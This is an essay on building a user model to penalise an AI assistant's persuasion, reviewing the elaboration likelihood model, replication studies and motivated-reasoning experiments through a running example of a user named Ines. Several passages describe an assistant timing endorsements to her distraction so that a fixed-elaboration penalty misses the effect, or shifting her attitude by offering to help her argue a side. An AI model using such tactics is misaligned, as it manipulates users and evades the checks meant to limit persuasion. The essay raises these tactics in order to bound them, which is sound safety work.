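People differ in how much they think about the same message, and one person's attention varies from day to day. On a Sunday, Ines might read every sentence of the assistant's reply about a fasting trial. On a Tuesday, standing in a queue, she may notice only that the reply mentions a professor. These are different processes in the best-known theory of persuasion, but a rule with a fixed inference slope treats them alike. A builder who adopts the theory therefore has to add a variable for how much the user thinks.

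### The elaboration likelihood model

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo introduced the elaboration likelihood model in 1981. Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the arguments in a message. It is low unless the person has both the motivation and the ability to think about them. People are more motivated when the outcome affects them personally or when they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ability depends on factors such as what the person already knows and whether anything distracts them.

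The quality of a message's arguments determines how much a person's attitude changes at high elaboration, while at low elaboration the person relies on cues, which are features of the message other than its arguments, such as an attractive or expert source. Petty and Cacioppo call these the central and peripheral routes to persuasion, though they are the ends of a continuum. As elaboration rises, arguments matter more and cues matter less (the trade-off postulate). Petty and Cacioppo also hold that attitudes formed through thought last longer. If they are right, a builder would need to use elaboration to set both the initial size of an attitude change and how quickly it fades.

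Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) wrote that there was some support for the idea that arguments matter more when an issue is personally relevant, but that fewer researchers had studied whether cues matter more when it is not. Two experiments from around 1970 had found that one cue, the source's credibility, mattered more to people with little involvement in the issue.

Length can also be a cue, which matters for an assistant that writes long answers. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that people who could recall little about an issue were more persuaded by long messages than by short ones. If Ines is new to fasting, a long reply may persuade her more than a short one that gives the same reasons.

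Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model, at about the same time. Systematic processing means examining the arguments, and heuristic processing means applying a simple rule such as "experts are usually right". Chaiken's theory puts more emphasis on the two happening together. In an experiment that Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran published in 1994, people who had an important task and an ambiguous message examined the content, but the credibility of the source biased their judgment of it. In this theory, thinking more about the arguments doesn't necessarily reduce the source's influence.

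### A version with one parameter

Petty and Cacioppo stated their theory in words. The simplest equation that expresses the trade-off is a weighted average:

attitude change = e × A + (1 − e) × C

Here e is elaboration on a scale from 0 to 1. A is the change the arguments would produce in someone who considered nothing else, and C is the change the cues would produce in someone who ignored the arguments.

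Suppose Ines rates fasting at 40 out of 100. If she thought only about the arguments, strong ones would raise her rating by 10 points and weak ones would lower it by 2, because flimsy reasons irritate her. A professor's endorsement would raise it by 6 if she noticed nothing else.

| Reply | Reading carefully, e = 0.8 | Distracted, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, no endorsement | +8.0 | +2.0 |
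| Weak arguments, professor's endorsement | −0.4 | +4.4 |

The strong arguments work better on Sunday, and the endorsement on Tuesday. A model with e fixed at 0.8 would predict almost no shift from the second reply, so an assistant trained with a penalty based on that model could use endorsements and be penalized very little.

For many purposes e makes no difference. If Ines is careful half the time and distracted half the time, and the assistant picks one of the two replies at random, the average shift is 3.5 points. A model that always uses e = 0.5 predicts 5 points for the first reply and 2 for the second, which is also 3.5 on average. But suppose the assistant learns to give arguments when she is careful and endorsements when she is distracted. The average shift is then 6.2 points, but the model with e fixed at 0.5 still predicts 3.5. A builder therefore needs e mainly when the assistant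 can detect or influence how much the user is thinking.

Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann ran an experiment in 1983 that varied everything the equation needs. They showed 160 students an advertisement for a disposable razor. Some students expected to choose a brand of razor afterwards, and the others expected a different reward. The advertisement contained strong or weak arguments and showed either celebrities or ordinary citizens. From the average attitudes in each group, on a scale centred on zero, one can calculate these differences:

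| Difference in attitude | Expected to choose a razor | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Strong minus weak arguments | 3.12 | 0.87 |
| Celebrities minus citizens | −0.22 | 1.10 |

If e is 1 for the students who expected to choose a razor, it is 0.87/3.12 = 0.28 for the others. The full effect of the celebrities is then 1.10/0.72 = 1.53. The equation fits reasonably well, since it predicts a celebrity effect of 0 among the involved students and the observed effect was −0.22.

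To apply the equation to Ines, a builder would have to measure all of the following:

- the argument term A, for each kind of argument the assistant might use
- the cue term C, for each kind of cue, including length and tone
- her elaboration e when she reads the message, through something like her reading time or what she remembers afterwards
- how e depends on things the assistant controls, such as when it raises a subject and how long its replies are.

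An experiment that varies only the arguments can't provide these. If strong arguments move people 3 points further than weak ones, e might be 0.3 with a full difference of 10 points or 0.6 with a full difference of 5. The builder can compare e between groups, but can't find its value in either group unless the experiment also varies a cue.

The argument term has another difficulty. Researchers usually call an argument strong if it evokes mostly favourable thoughts in a pretest, and weak if it evokes mostly unfavourable ones. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that such pretests mix an argument's strength with its valence, which is roughly how desirable the thing it mentions is. The razor advertisement, for example, claimed that the razor "floats in water with a minimum of rust". A reader could be sure that this is true and still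 not care. In a user model with separate variables for belief and attitude, evidence for a claim should change the belief, and the desirability of what the claim describes should affect the attitude.

### Need for cognition and Many Labs 3

If the model is right, the quality of an argument should matter more to people who enjoy thinking. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested this in 1983 with just over a hundred students who had scored in the top or bottom third on a need for cognition scale. The students read strong or weak arguments for introducing comprehensive exams at their university, then rated the quality of the arguments and how persuaded they were.

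The effects were very large. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside the variation due to other factors. It was 59 per cent for argument quality and 17 per cent for the interaction between argument quality and need for cognition, meaning the difference between the two groups in how much argument quality mattered. Strong arguments scored about 3.3 standard deviations above weak ones among students who enjoyed thinking and about 1.5 among those who didn't, so the second group's e in the equation is a little under half of the first group's.

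*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the study as one of ten experiments run at 20 sites in the United States and Canada. The 2,365 students in this analysis again rated strong arguments above weak ones, but argument quality accounted for only 3.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. The interaction between argument quality and need for cognition was close to zero (p = 0.72), and the upper end of its 95 per cent interval was 0.2 per cent of the variation. Even at that upper end, a student one standard deviation above the average in need for cognition would respond to argument quality only about a quarter more strongly than an average student.

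Ebersole and colleagues measured need for cognition with a shorter questionnaire than the original study, with a reliability of 0.67 against 0.87 for the full version. The lower reliability would shrink the estimated interaction by about 12 per cent, which is too little to explain its disappearance. They also used the whole range of scores instead of the top and bottom thirds, but the interaction still didn't appear when they repeated the analysis with only those thirds.

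Ebersole and colleagues considered whether the interaction was hard to detect because the arguments had less effect than in 1983. If so, the interaction should have been larger at sites where argument quality had more effect. Across the 20 sites, the correlation between the two effects was −0.39, the opposite direction, though the estimate is imprecise with so few sites.

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the replication had limitations which earlier research on the model could explain. In 2017 Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested some of these explanations by comparing the Many Labs 3 protocol with a revised one. They found the interaction with the revised protocol but not with the original. Their test was a better response than the criticism alone, because other laboratories could check its prediction.

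Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, checked it at nine sites with 1,219 people. With the revised protocol, they also found the interaction, but at f² = 0.025 (95 per cent interval 0.006 to 0.056) it was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had reported. Here f² is the variation a factor explains divided by the variation the analysis leaves unexplained. They did not replicate the revised protocol's advantage over the Many Labs 3 protocol (p = 0.135), but they still recommend the revised protocol, with large samples, for future research.

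The gap between strong and weak arguments grows by about 0.32 standard deviations (interval about 0.15 to 0.47) for each standard deviation of need for cognition, so the effect is not negligible despite an f² of 0.025. The upper end of the Many Labs 3 interval corresponds to only 0.09, so the two estimates conflict, even though the direct comparison of the protocols found no reliable difference. That comparison doesn't prove that the protocols are equivalent, and nobody can yet say which estimate would apply to Ines.

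Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue more generally that a replication contributes little to theory when its result has several possible explanations. They are especially concerned that a questionnaire may not measure the same thing in the new sample, and they think replicators should test such explanations as carefully as anyone claiming a new effect. This demand is fair but less useful to a builder, who has to predict what happens when a questionnaire is short and nobody has tuned the arguments. The builder can't count on an effect in a chat window if it depends on a particular protocol.

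Many Labs 3 measured how good people thought the arguments were, but Ines could admire an argument for fasting without liking fasting any more than before. Need for cognition is also a stable trait, so a builder can learn little from these experiments about how Ines differs between Sunday and Tuesday.

### Involvement, and the razor study repeated

Studies of involvement come closer to measuring that difference because they vary the situation. In *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues repeated the 1983 razor study with 673 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They confirmed three of 27 findings and concluded that the model doesn't describe how people process advertising today.

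That conclusion is too strong for the data. In the original study, 93 per cent of the involved students remembered that they would be choosing a razor, compared with 50 per cent in the Australian replication and 70 to 75 per cent in the other two. Only 36 per cent of the Australian and American participants recognized the celebrities, compared with 94 per cent in the original study. Kerr and colleagues also replaced the original arguments with claims from razor manufacturers' websites. In Australia and the United States, people found the strong arguments no more persuasive than the weak ones, so those two experiments couldn't show whether involvement increases the effect of argument quality.

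The British replication was a better test, since people there did rate the strong arguments as more persuasive. Argument strength affected the attitudes of the uninvolved participants but had no significant effect on the involved ones, the reverse of the prediction. However, the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.11). Participants also liked the razor better when ordinary citizens endorsed it than when British celebrities did. A builder who had copied the 1983 celebrity effect into a model of British consumers would have got its direction wrong.

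Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable to the theory, though they don't give a value for e. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter covered 134 effects and broadly confirmed the central prediction. This supports the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain because published experiments tend to overstate effects, and the effect was much smaller in Many Labs 3 than in 1983.

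*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) showed that the effect of involvement depends on the kind of involvement. An issue can matter to people because it touches their values, because it affects outcomes they want, or because of the impression they make on others. Ines could care about fasting because she wants to live longer, or because her running club treats it as a mark of discipline. A builder therefore can't set e from a single measure of how much she cares.

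Even involvement in outcomes, the kind closest to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, has not had consistent effects. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University dissertation, describes the results of earlier tests as "somewhat unstable". It proposes that involvement leads to even-handed thinking only in people who know little about the subject, and two experiments gave the idea some support. If so, Ines may think in a different way after six weeks of conversations than at the start, even if she thinks just as much.

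Kerr and colleagues also cite Johnson and Eagly's concern that only researchers associated with Petty and Cacioppo could get results that matched the theory. Petty, Cacioppo and two colleagues had argued in 1987 that replications probably failed because they changed or left out essential features of the original experiments. In the nine-site study, an independent team used the defenders' own design and found the predicted interaction, but also found that the defenders' estimate was much too high.

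### One feature in several roles

Critics' deeper objection is that the theory is too flexible to test. In the elaboration likelihood model, the same feature of a message can act as a cue, serve as an argument, bias how people judge the arguments, or motivate them to think more. For example, a professor's endorsement of fasting can persuade Ines directly when she is distracted. When she is attentive, it can count as a piece of evidence, or make her read an ambiguous trial more favourably. It might also get her to read the reply more closely, which would make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so.

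Martin Heesacker, Petty and Cacioppo reported a result of this last kind in 1983. A credible source affected people who were not naturally inclined to examine a message, and the researchers suggested that it did so by encouraging them to scrutinize the arguments. An endorsement can therefore raise Ines's attitude, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the theory can explain each outcome.

Defenders answer that elaboration determines which role a feature plays. The feature should act as a cue when elaboration is low, and as an argument or a bias when it is high. In between, when people are unsure whether the message is worth thinking about, the feature should affect how much they think. This makes the theory testable if researchers measure elaboration separately and before they look at the result. The explanation is circular if they infer low elaboration from the fact that the endorsement worked.

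Argument quality raises a similar problem. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that if strong arguments are defined as those that evoke favourable thoughts, a researcher can always blame a failed test on the arguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) describes an alternative, which is to grade arguments by explicit criteria, such as whether there are reasons to doubt a premise. This would suit a builder better because graders could apply the criteria to the assistant's replies before any user has read them.

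Other psychologists doubt that there are two processes. In a rival theory, the unimodel, people use a single process for all information. A professor's endorsement and a description of a trial are both evidence, but the endorsement is shorter and easier to process. This fits well with the Bayesian rule, in which trust in a source affects the likelihood ratio of what it reports. In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff reviewed the experimental literature and preferred Daniel Kahneman's theory that mental capacity is elastic. If people can expand their capacity when a task demands it, they can attend to arguments and cues together.

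### A direct test against a Bayesian model

In the Bayesian account, people always use both the argument and the reliability of its source, whereas in the elaboration likelihood model they shift from one to the other. Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tested both accounts in the same experiment and believe they were the first to do so.

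The 260 participants read four short stories in which a woman was deciding on a purchase or a bet, such as which headphones to buy. Half of them read versions in which the woman knew the subject well and had a good reason to care, and the other half read versions in which she knew little and had little at stake. A man then recommended one of the options. He was either an honest expert or a deceptive person with no relevant expertise, and he offered either data or mere opinion. Participants estimated how likely the woman was to follow his advice.

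The source and the argument both mattered in each half of the sample. Reliable sources raised the estimated probability by 0.26 on average, and unreliable ones lowered it by 0.17. Strong arguments raised it by 0.11, and weak ones lowered it by 0.01. A statistical model with only the argument and the source explained 55 per cent of the variation, and adding elaboration raised this to 56 per cent. The Bayesian predictions matched the responses closely (R² = 0.85), but any model that ranks an honest expert with data above a deceptive amateur with an opinion would do fairly well on these stories.

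Elaboration mattered in one respect. When the woman had knowledge and a reason to care, the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones was 0.19 with a reliable source but only 0.08 with an unreliable one. Madsen and Wong found no such interaction when she had neither. They suggest that people work out what an unreliable source implies about a good argument only when they are thinking hard, because doing so takes effort. This is plausible, but the three-way interaction behind it is barely significant (p = 0.047) and needs to be replicated.

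The design is a weak test of elaboration, as Madsen and Wong partly acknowledge. They varied how much a fictional woman would think, but participants could read every story with the same care. The answers show how people expect someone else to respond to advice, and people may not know that an expert's name persuades them more when they are standing in a queue. The source may also have looked more important than it is, because each story described both his honesty and his expertise but gave only one argument. Madsen and Wong expect that the results would also be hard to explain with a formal version of the elaboration likelihood model, but they note that the comparison is limited because the Bayesian model is mathematical and the elaboration likelihood model makes only verbal predictions.

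Even so, the result is a reason to doubt the equation's (1 − e) term, which makes the source's influence fall whenever the arguments' influence rises. For a reply with strong arguments and a professor's endorsement, the equation predicts that Ines will move 9.2 points if she reads carefully and 6.8 if she is distracted. If both the arguments and the endorsement could have their full effect, she would move 16 points.

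### Using elaboration as a bound

A builder has no published value of e to copy. The razor study implies that uninvolved readers use the arguments 28 per cent as much as involved readers do. Many Labs 3 found almost no difference between people who like thinking and people who don't, while the nine-site study found a moderate one. None of the three studies measured the attention of people using an AI assistant.

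A developer could run a suitable experiment, which would have to assign arguments, endorsements and distractions at random and measure attitudes before and after. It would need about 315 people to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction as large as the one in the nine-site study, or about 1,300 if the true value is at the lower end of that study's interval. The experiment would give average weights for attentive and distracted users, but the developer would still have to guess from Ines's typing and reading speed which kind of user she is at the moment. Until somebody has validated such a guess, e should not be a fitted parameter for individual users.

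The sensible choice is to leave e out of the central prediction and use it as a bound. The central prediction can give arguments and sources constant weights, estimated from people like the assistant's users. To set the penalty, the builder varies the weights on arguments and cues separately, each between a low and a high value, and bases the penalty on the largest shift that results.

With weights between 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty is 8 points for the strong arguments and 4.4 for the weak arguments with an endorsement. The average penalty, 6.2, equals the shift from an assistant that times its replies to Ines's attention, so the penalty now accounts for that timing. The penalty for a reply with both strong arguments and an endorsement is 12.8, more than the trade-off equation would ever predict. The disadvantage is that an assistant that ignores her state of mind is also penalized 6.2 points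 when it moves her by only 3.5.

A range of 0.3 to 1 would cover the 1983 razor study, which has the widest gap among these experiments. If the assistant can't detect or influence a user's distraction, the builder can drop the bound and keep the constant weights.

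## Deciding whether to add motivated reasoning

None of the rules so far depends on what Ines would like to be true. By the fourth week she has paid for a fasting plan and recommended it to two friends, and she would rather not hear that it doesn't work. Motivated reasoning means processing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, in a way that one's prior beliefs don't justify. Researchers have argued about it for decades, mostly using American party politics as the test case, and a builder has to decide whether to give it a separate term in the user model.

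### A push or a filter

The simplest version adds a constant to the log-odds rule. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, uses an equation of this form:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × m

Here m is how much more the person wants the claim to be true than false, and φ is their susceptibility to such wishes. The formula is Bayes' rule when φ = 0. If φ is above 0, the person acts as if every message came with a second one supporting the conclusion they prefer. An experiment can estimate only the product φm, because a strong wish and a high susceptibility have the same effect.

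In a second version, motivated reasoning works as a filter. People are more likely to take in a piece of evidence if it is welcome, so welcome evidence gets more weight on average than unwelcome evidence. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses this version.

The push and the filter can give the same result for a strong message but different results for a weak one. Suppose a mild caveat about fasting has a log likelihood ratio of −0.10 and Ines's push is 0.20. She ends up 0.10 *more* convinced. A filter can at worst reduce the caveat's effect to zero. The push also moves her when a message contains no evidence, which the filter can't do.

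Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe three ways in which wanting to keep a belief could affect how people update it. People may look for information that agrees with the belief, judge information to be weaker the further it is from what they already believe, and think up counterarguments to information that contradicts the belief. The search for agreeable information belongs in the part of the user model that predicts what Ines reads. The biased judgment acts as a filter that reduces the effect of disagreeable information. Counterarguments can push the belief in the opposite direction from the information, since someone who answers one objection with three replies may finish more confident than before.

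### Why one update cannot identify the cause

Suppose Ines gives the claim a probability of 0.60 and then reads about a trial that found no benefit, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Bayes' rule takes her to 0.33, but she says 0.50. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Belief before | Effect of the trial in log-odds | Push | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, source trusted | 0.60 | −1.10 | 0 | 0.33 |
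| She wants fasting to work | 0.60 | −1.10 | +0.69 | 0.50 |
| She distrusts the source | 0.60 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.50 |
| She was surer than anyone knew | 0.75 | −1.10 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the earlier trust formula, with q = 0.5, the distrust in the third row means she thinks the source is reliable with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Asking Ines for her belief beforehand would rule out the last row, if she answered accurately. A second trial seems to help with the other rows. If the same source reports a favourable trial with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the push applies again, Ines goes from 0.50 to 0.86. Someone who merely distrusted the source would go to 0.60. But a Bayesian might think the source is biased against fasting, and expect a favourable report with probability 0.375 if the claim is true and 0.0625 if it is false. This person goes from 0.60 to 0.50 after the first report and to 0.86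 after the second, exactly as Ines does.

Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proves that in a natural model of belief with both accuracy and directional motives, every motivated person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" who holds the same beliefs after any signal. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same article therefore can't show whether either group is motivated, and finding a Bayesian explanation that fits the data is no evidence against directional motives.

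Motivated reasoning sometimes makes no difference to a penalty that compares Ines's log-odds under the assistant's policy and under the baseline. If her wish adds the same constant to both, it cancels, like any other shared error. But a shift that occurs with each message doesn't cancel, because the assistant may send more messages than she would otherwise read.

The cause also matters if the assistant can act on it. Druckman and McGrath point out that persuading someone who doubts the source means meeting or changing their standards of credibility, while persuading someone who is defending a conclusion means changing what they want. An assistant might learn to cite journals that Ines respects, or to assure her that her friends won't think less of her for changing her mind. A user model with only a trust variable wouldn't account for the second tactic.

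### The classic studies

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students on both sides of the death penalty debate the same mixed evidence about whether executions deter crime. Supporters said afterwards that they had become more supportive, and opponents more opposed. In 2006 Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported a similar pattern in people who had read a balanced set of political arguments. Participants accepted the arguments they agreed with and dismissed the others.

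Neither result requires a motive. Suppose a supporter gives deterrence a probability of 0.80 and an opponent gives it 0.20, and each reads one study in favour and one against. If each finds the study on their own side more credible, and gives it a likelihood ratio of 3 and the other study 1.5, the supporter moves to 0.89 and the opponent to 0.11. Their disagreement grows from 0.60 to 0.78 although both follow Bayes' rule. They only need to differ about which researchers to trust, and they may have had honest reasons for that before the experiment began.

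Values can have the same effect. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) discusses an argument from Taber and Lodge's materials that handgun accidents kill very few young children compared with other accidents. A supporter of gun control might reject it because they care more about those children than about the right to own a gun. Kim also objects more generally that most of these studies never randomized the motive. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made much the same criticism in 2020.

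One version of the theory is Dan Kahan's motivated numeracy. Kahan and colleagues gave people a small table of results and asked which conclusion it supported. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, their skill helped mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan attributed this to people using their ability to protect their group's views. But someone confident that such bans work also has an honest reason to recheck a table that seems to show they don't, and a numerate person is better able to do so.

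Later evidence counts against the idea. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had already tested a broader form of the hypothesis in *Bayesian or biased?* by comparing people's beliefs after new information with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the benchmark, and there was little evidence that it magnified political bias. A builder therefore has no good reason to model clever users as more biased than others.

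Ratings of arguments are even weaker evidence of motivated reasoning. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann reported in *Cognition* in 2025 that prior beliefs affect how good people think an everyday argument is more than its actual quality does. This effect doesn't require motivated reasoning, because if Ines already has good grounds to think a conclusion is false, she is right to suspect an argument for it, whatever she hopes.

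### Backfire

A message backfires if it moves people away from the position it supports. In the best-known demonstration, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) reported that corrections in mock news articles, for instance about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, strengthened some readers' false beliefs. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran 36 versions of the design on a range of issues. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports that Wood and Porter found backfire in only one, and that the original result on Iraq did not reappear. Even if corrections had no effect, 36 tests at the usual significance threshold would produce about one significant backfire by chance.

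Guess and Coppock ran three large experiments. The first took place about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, with 2,122 people from a nationally representative sample. Participants saw graphs that linked gun control to fewer or more deaths and assaults, in materials modelled on those of Lord, Ross and Lepper. On the measure of belief, the control group averaged 0.69, the group with favourable evidence 0.72 and the group with unfavourable evidence 0.62, each with a standard error of 0.02. Attitudes to gun control hardly changed. Guess and Coppock found no backfire in any of the three experiments, even among the people whose earlier opinions should have made it most likely.

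They acknowledge that an average can't show that nobody backfired. They also checked whether opinions became more spread out after the evidence, as would be expected if people moved in opposite directions, and found no such change. But this check is not very sensitive. Suppose a tenth of the participants moved the wrong way by 0.5 standard deviations and the rest moved the right way by 0.3. If those movements were unrelated to where people started, the standard deviation would grow by less than 3 per cent, too little to detect reliably with about 700 people per group. The evidence rules out backfire as the typical response of large groups, but a small minority could still respond that way.

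The absence of backfire limits the size of any push. A typical persuasive article moves people by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in log-odds. If every unwelcome article also produced an opposing push of 0.5, most would backfire, and researchers would have noticed.

Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand studied resistance more generally. They showed Americans 48 messages on 24 policy issues, each contradicting the position of the participants' own party leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Some participants also learned the leader's position. Knowing it changed their attitudes, often more than the arguments did, but did not meaningfully reduce the arguments' effect. People seem to have added the two as independent pieces of information. A strong filter should have made the arguments less persuasive once people knew their own leader disagreed. The result doesn't show whether they followed the leader out of loyalty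 or out of honest trust in the leader's judgment, since both predict it.

Some cases of backfire remain. In 2014 Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a misperception about vaccines could lower the intention to vaccinate among people who were already averse to it, and Nyhan and Reifler replicated this in 2015. An intention, however, is closer to a preference than to a belief. Druckman and McGrath cite another experiment, in which three of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change reduced support for it among Republicans. Those messages came from a named former congressman, so the source may have caused the drop. Under Bayes' rule, people can move away from the position of a well-informed speaker whose interests they think are opposed to theirs.

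### Messages that contain no evidence

Thaler's experiment avoids the identification problem by removing the evidence. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, by giving the figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. For each question, a source then told them that the true answer was above or below their figure. The source either always told the truth or never did, and they had to say how likely it was to be truthful.

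The participants thought both messages equally likely, so neither should have affected their trust in the source. In Grether's rule, the log likelihood ratio is 0, so the inference slope has no effect, and any weight on prior trust is the same for both messages. The rule therefore predicts the same trust after either message, whatever its parameters.

People nevertheless trusted a message more when it suited their party, by 9.1 percentage points (standard error 0.6). The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics. Thaler's estimates imply that the difference rose from about 4 points for people who only slightly preferred one party to about 14 for those who rated the two as far apart as possible. Participants also trusted messages more when the messages said they had outperformed other people, so the effect isn't confined to politics. Thaler reports that a preregistered replication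 on a new sample a year later gave the same results.

This is the best evidence that motives affect updating at all. Another possible explanation is that people gave a careless first answer, then moved towards their real, more partisan belief when they thought again. Thaler found no sign that they thought longer about welcome messages. They spent 14.6 seconds on those and 14.8 on unwelcome ones.

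Average trust was about 0.62 for welcome messages and 0.53 for unwelcome ones, which corresponds to a push of roughly 0.19 in log-odds. People still leaned towards believing the unwelcome messages, and usually revised their answers towards them too. They followed welcome messages somewhat more, but this difference nearly vanished once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted each message. The motive seems to have changed people's answers by changing their trust. A builder who measures Ines's trust in each message may therefore already have captured most of her motivated reasoning, and adding a separate push would count it twice.

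A builder also should not add 0.19 to every message, because twenty messages without any evidence would then take Ines from 0.60 to 0.98. Thaler's participants received only one message per question, so the experiment does not show that the effect accumulates. Results are mixed in experiments where the signals do contain evidence. Thaler cites three papers that found stronger updating from good news than from bad, and five that did not.

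### Changing the order of the information

An assistant would not normally write messages like Thaler's. Little and Nunnari designed a test for real political arguments, whose likelihood ratios nobody knows. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian who learns two things ends up with the same belief whichever comes first.

A filter breaks this rule. Suppose Ines's running club recommends fasting, and she also reads about the trial that found no benefit (log likelihood ratio −1.10). She takes in the trial with probability 0.8 if she hasn't yet heard the club's view, but only 0.5 if she has, because she is then more inclined to skip it. Her expected change from the trial is −0.88 in the first case and −0.55 in the second, although she has seen the same information in both. The test assumes that she doesn't reconsider the trial after learning the club's view.

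In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot proposals that had supporters in both parties. They saw endorsements from politicians of one party and a reason for or against the proposal, in random order. An endorsement from their own party raised support by 11.9 points compared with one from the other party. A reason in favour raised it by 5.5 points compared with one against. Participants also rated the quality of reasons about 10 points higher when the reasons agreed with their earlier opinion. Earlier researchers took this sort of pattern as proof of motivated reasoning.

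But order made no detectable difference. If partisanship acts as a filter, endorsements should have more influence when they come first. They had slightly less, by 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.9. The same people showed the classic pattern but not the order effect, which is the stricter test of filtering. This suggests that the classic pattern reflects what they already believed.

The null result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because other departures from Bayes' rule also produce order effects. If people keep only 88 per cent of their earlier log-odds with each new message, which is the average in the sequential card experiments, an endorsement that comes first should lose about 1.4 of its 11.9 points. That loss could mask a filter worth up to about 2.4 points, which is still small compared with the endorsement's effect.

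The second study replaced the endorsements with a task. Another 1,500 people read four pieces of information about each of three proposals, then wrote an argument for or against it. They earned a bonus if their argument was the more persuasive. A random draw decided which side they argued for. Some learned their side before reading the information and others afterwards.

People who learned their side after reading were 7.1 points more supportive of the proposal if they had argued for it than if they had argued against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was 4.7 points larger. Sides were assigned at random, so prior beliefs can't explain this. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Little and Nunnari estimate that about half of the extra effect arose during reading. They found no clear evidence that people remembered convenient information better. Part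 of the remaining effect may come from people changing their views twice, first when they learned their side and again when they wrote the argument.

For an AI assistant, this may be the most useful finding in the literature on motivated reasoning. If Ines asked for help with a post defending fasting to her running club, she would be gathering and arranging reasons for a side she knew from the start. The experiment suggests this would shift her attitude by more than the five points typical of a persuasive article. The assistant would only have to offer to help her write the post, without making any claim about fasting.

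### Hostile contexts

Kim's experiments are about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law known as Obamacare. In the first, people read an article arguing, with strong or weak evidence, that the law was raising or slowing the growth of health costs. Democrats and Republicans both moved in the direction of the article, and the partisan gap tended to narrow. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence, but it did not make them more biased. All eight estimates for unwelcome articles were statistically significant and in the direction of the article. A large push against unwelcome articles would have shown up here, since it should make weak articles move people in the opposite direction.

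The second experiment, with 4,506 participants, varied the emotional setting. Some participants first wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, and the others about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. The articles were either civil or contained insults, for example calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic". These are the average shifts towards the article's position, in percentage points:

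| Setting | Welcome article | Unwelcome article |
|---|---|---|
| Not hostile | 4 | 6 |
| Hostile | 7 | 3 |

Democrats and Republicans ended up slightly closer together in the non-hostile setting and about 5 points further apart in the hostile settings. Even there, unwelcome articles moved people in the intended direction on average.

Random assignment gave the groups the same knowledge and values on average, so the difference between the rows can't come from priors. But it may not all come from motives, because a reader who wants only the truth also has reason to distrust an author who resorts to insults. The writing task is a cleaner test because the article stays the same. Republicans who had written about disliking the other party were unmoved by a civil article that moved other Republicans by 6 points. But the task could also have worked by reminding people of reasons to doubt the article.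 The comparison group was also unusual, because its members had just been criticizing their own party, although the first experiment gave similar results without any such task.

The numbers fit a push of 3 points. They fit equally well with a filter that multiplies the effect of welcome articles by 1.75 and that of unwelcome ones by 0.5. The two would give different results for an unwelcome message that normally moves people by 1 point. With the push, the message would backfire by 2 points, while with the filter it would still move people half a point in the intended direction. Kim didn't test weak evidence in a hostile setting.

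Hostility evidently has limits in real politics too. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied a British survey that was under way when a video about the Partygate scandal unexpectedly came out. Even supporters of the governing party lowered their evaluation of the government. Onishi argues that partisans have little room for motivated reasoning when there is clear evidence of serious misconduct and of which party is responsible. The finding can't show whether motivated reasoning made the drop smaller, but it counts against any model in which loyal users never change their attitudes.

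### What to put in the model

By default, the user model should have no motive term. The builder should measure users' beliefs and their trust in the source before the message, then use the updating rule to predict how their beliefs will change. In most of these experiments, people on opposite sides moved in the same direction, and the best evidence for a motive suggests that trust already accounts for most of its effect.

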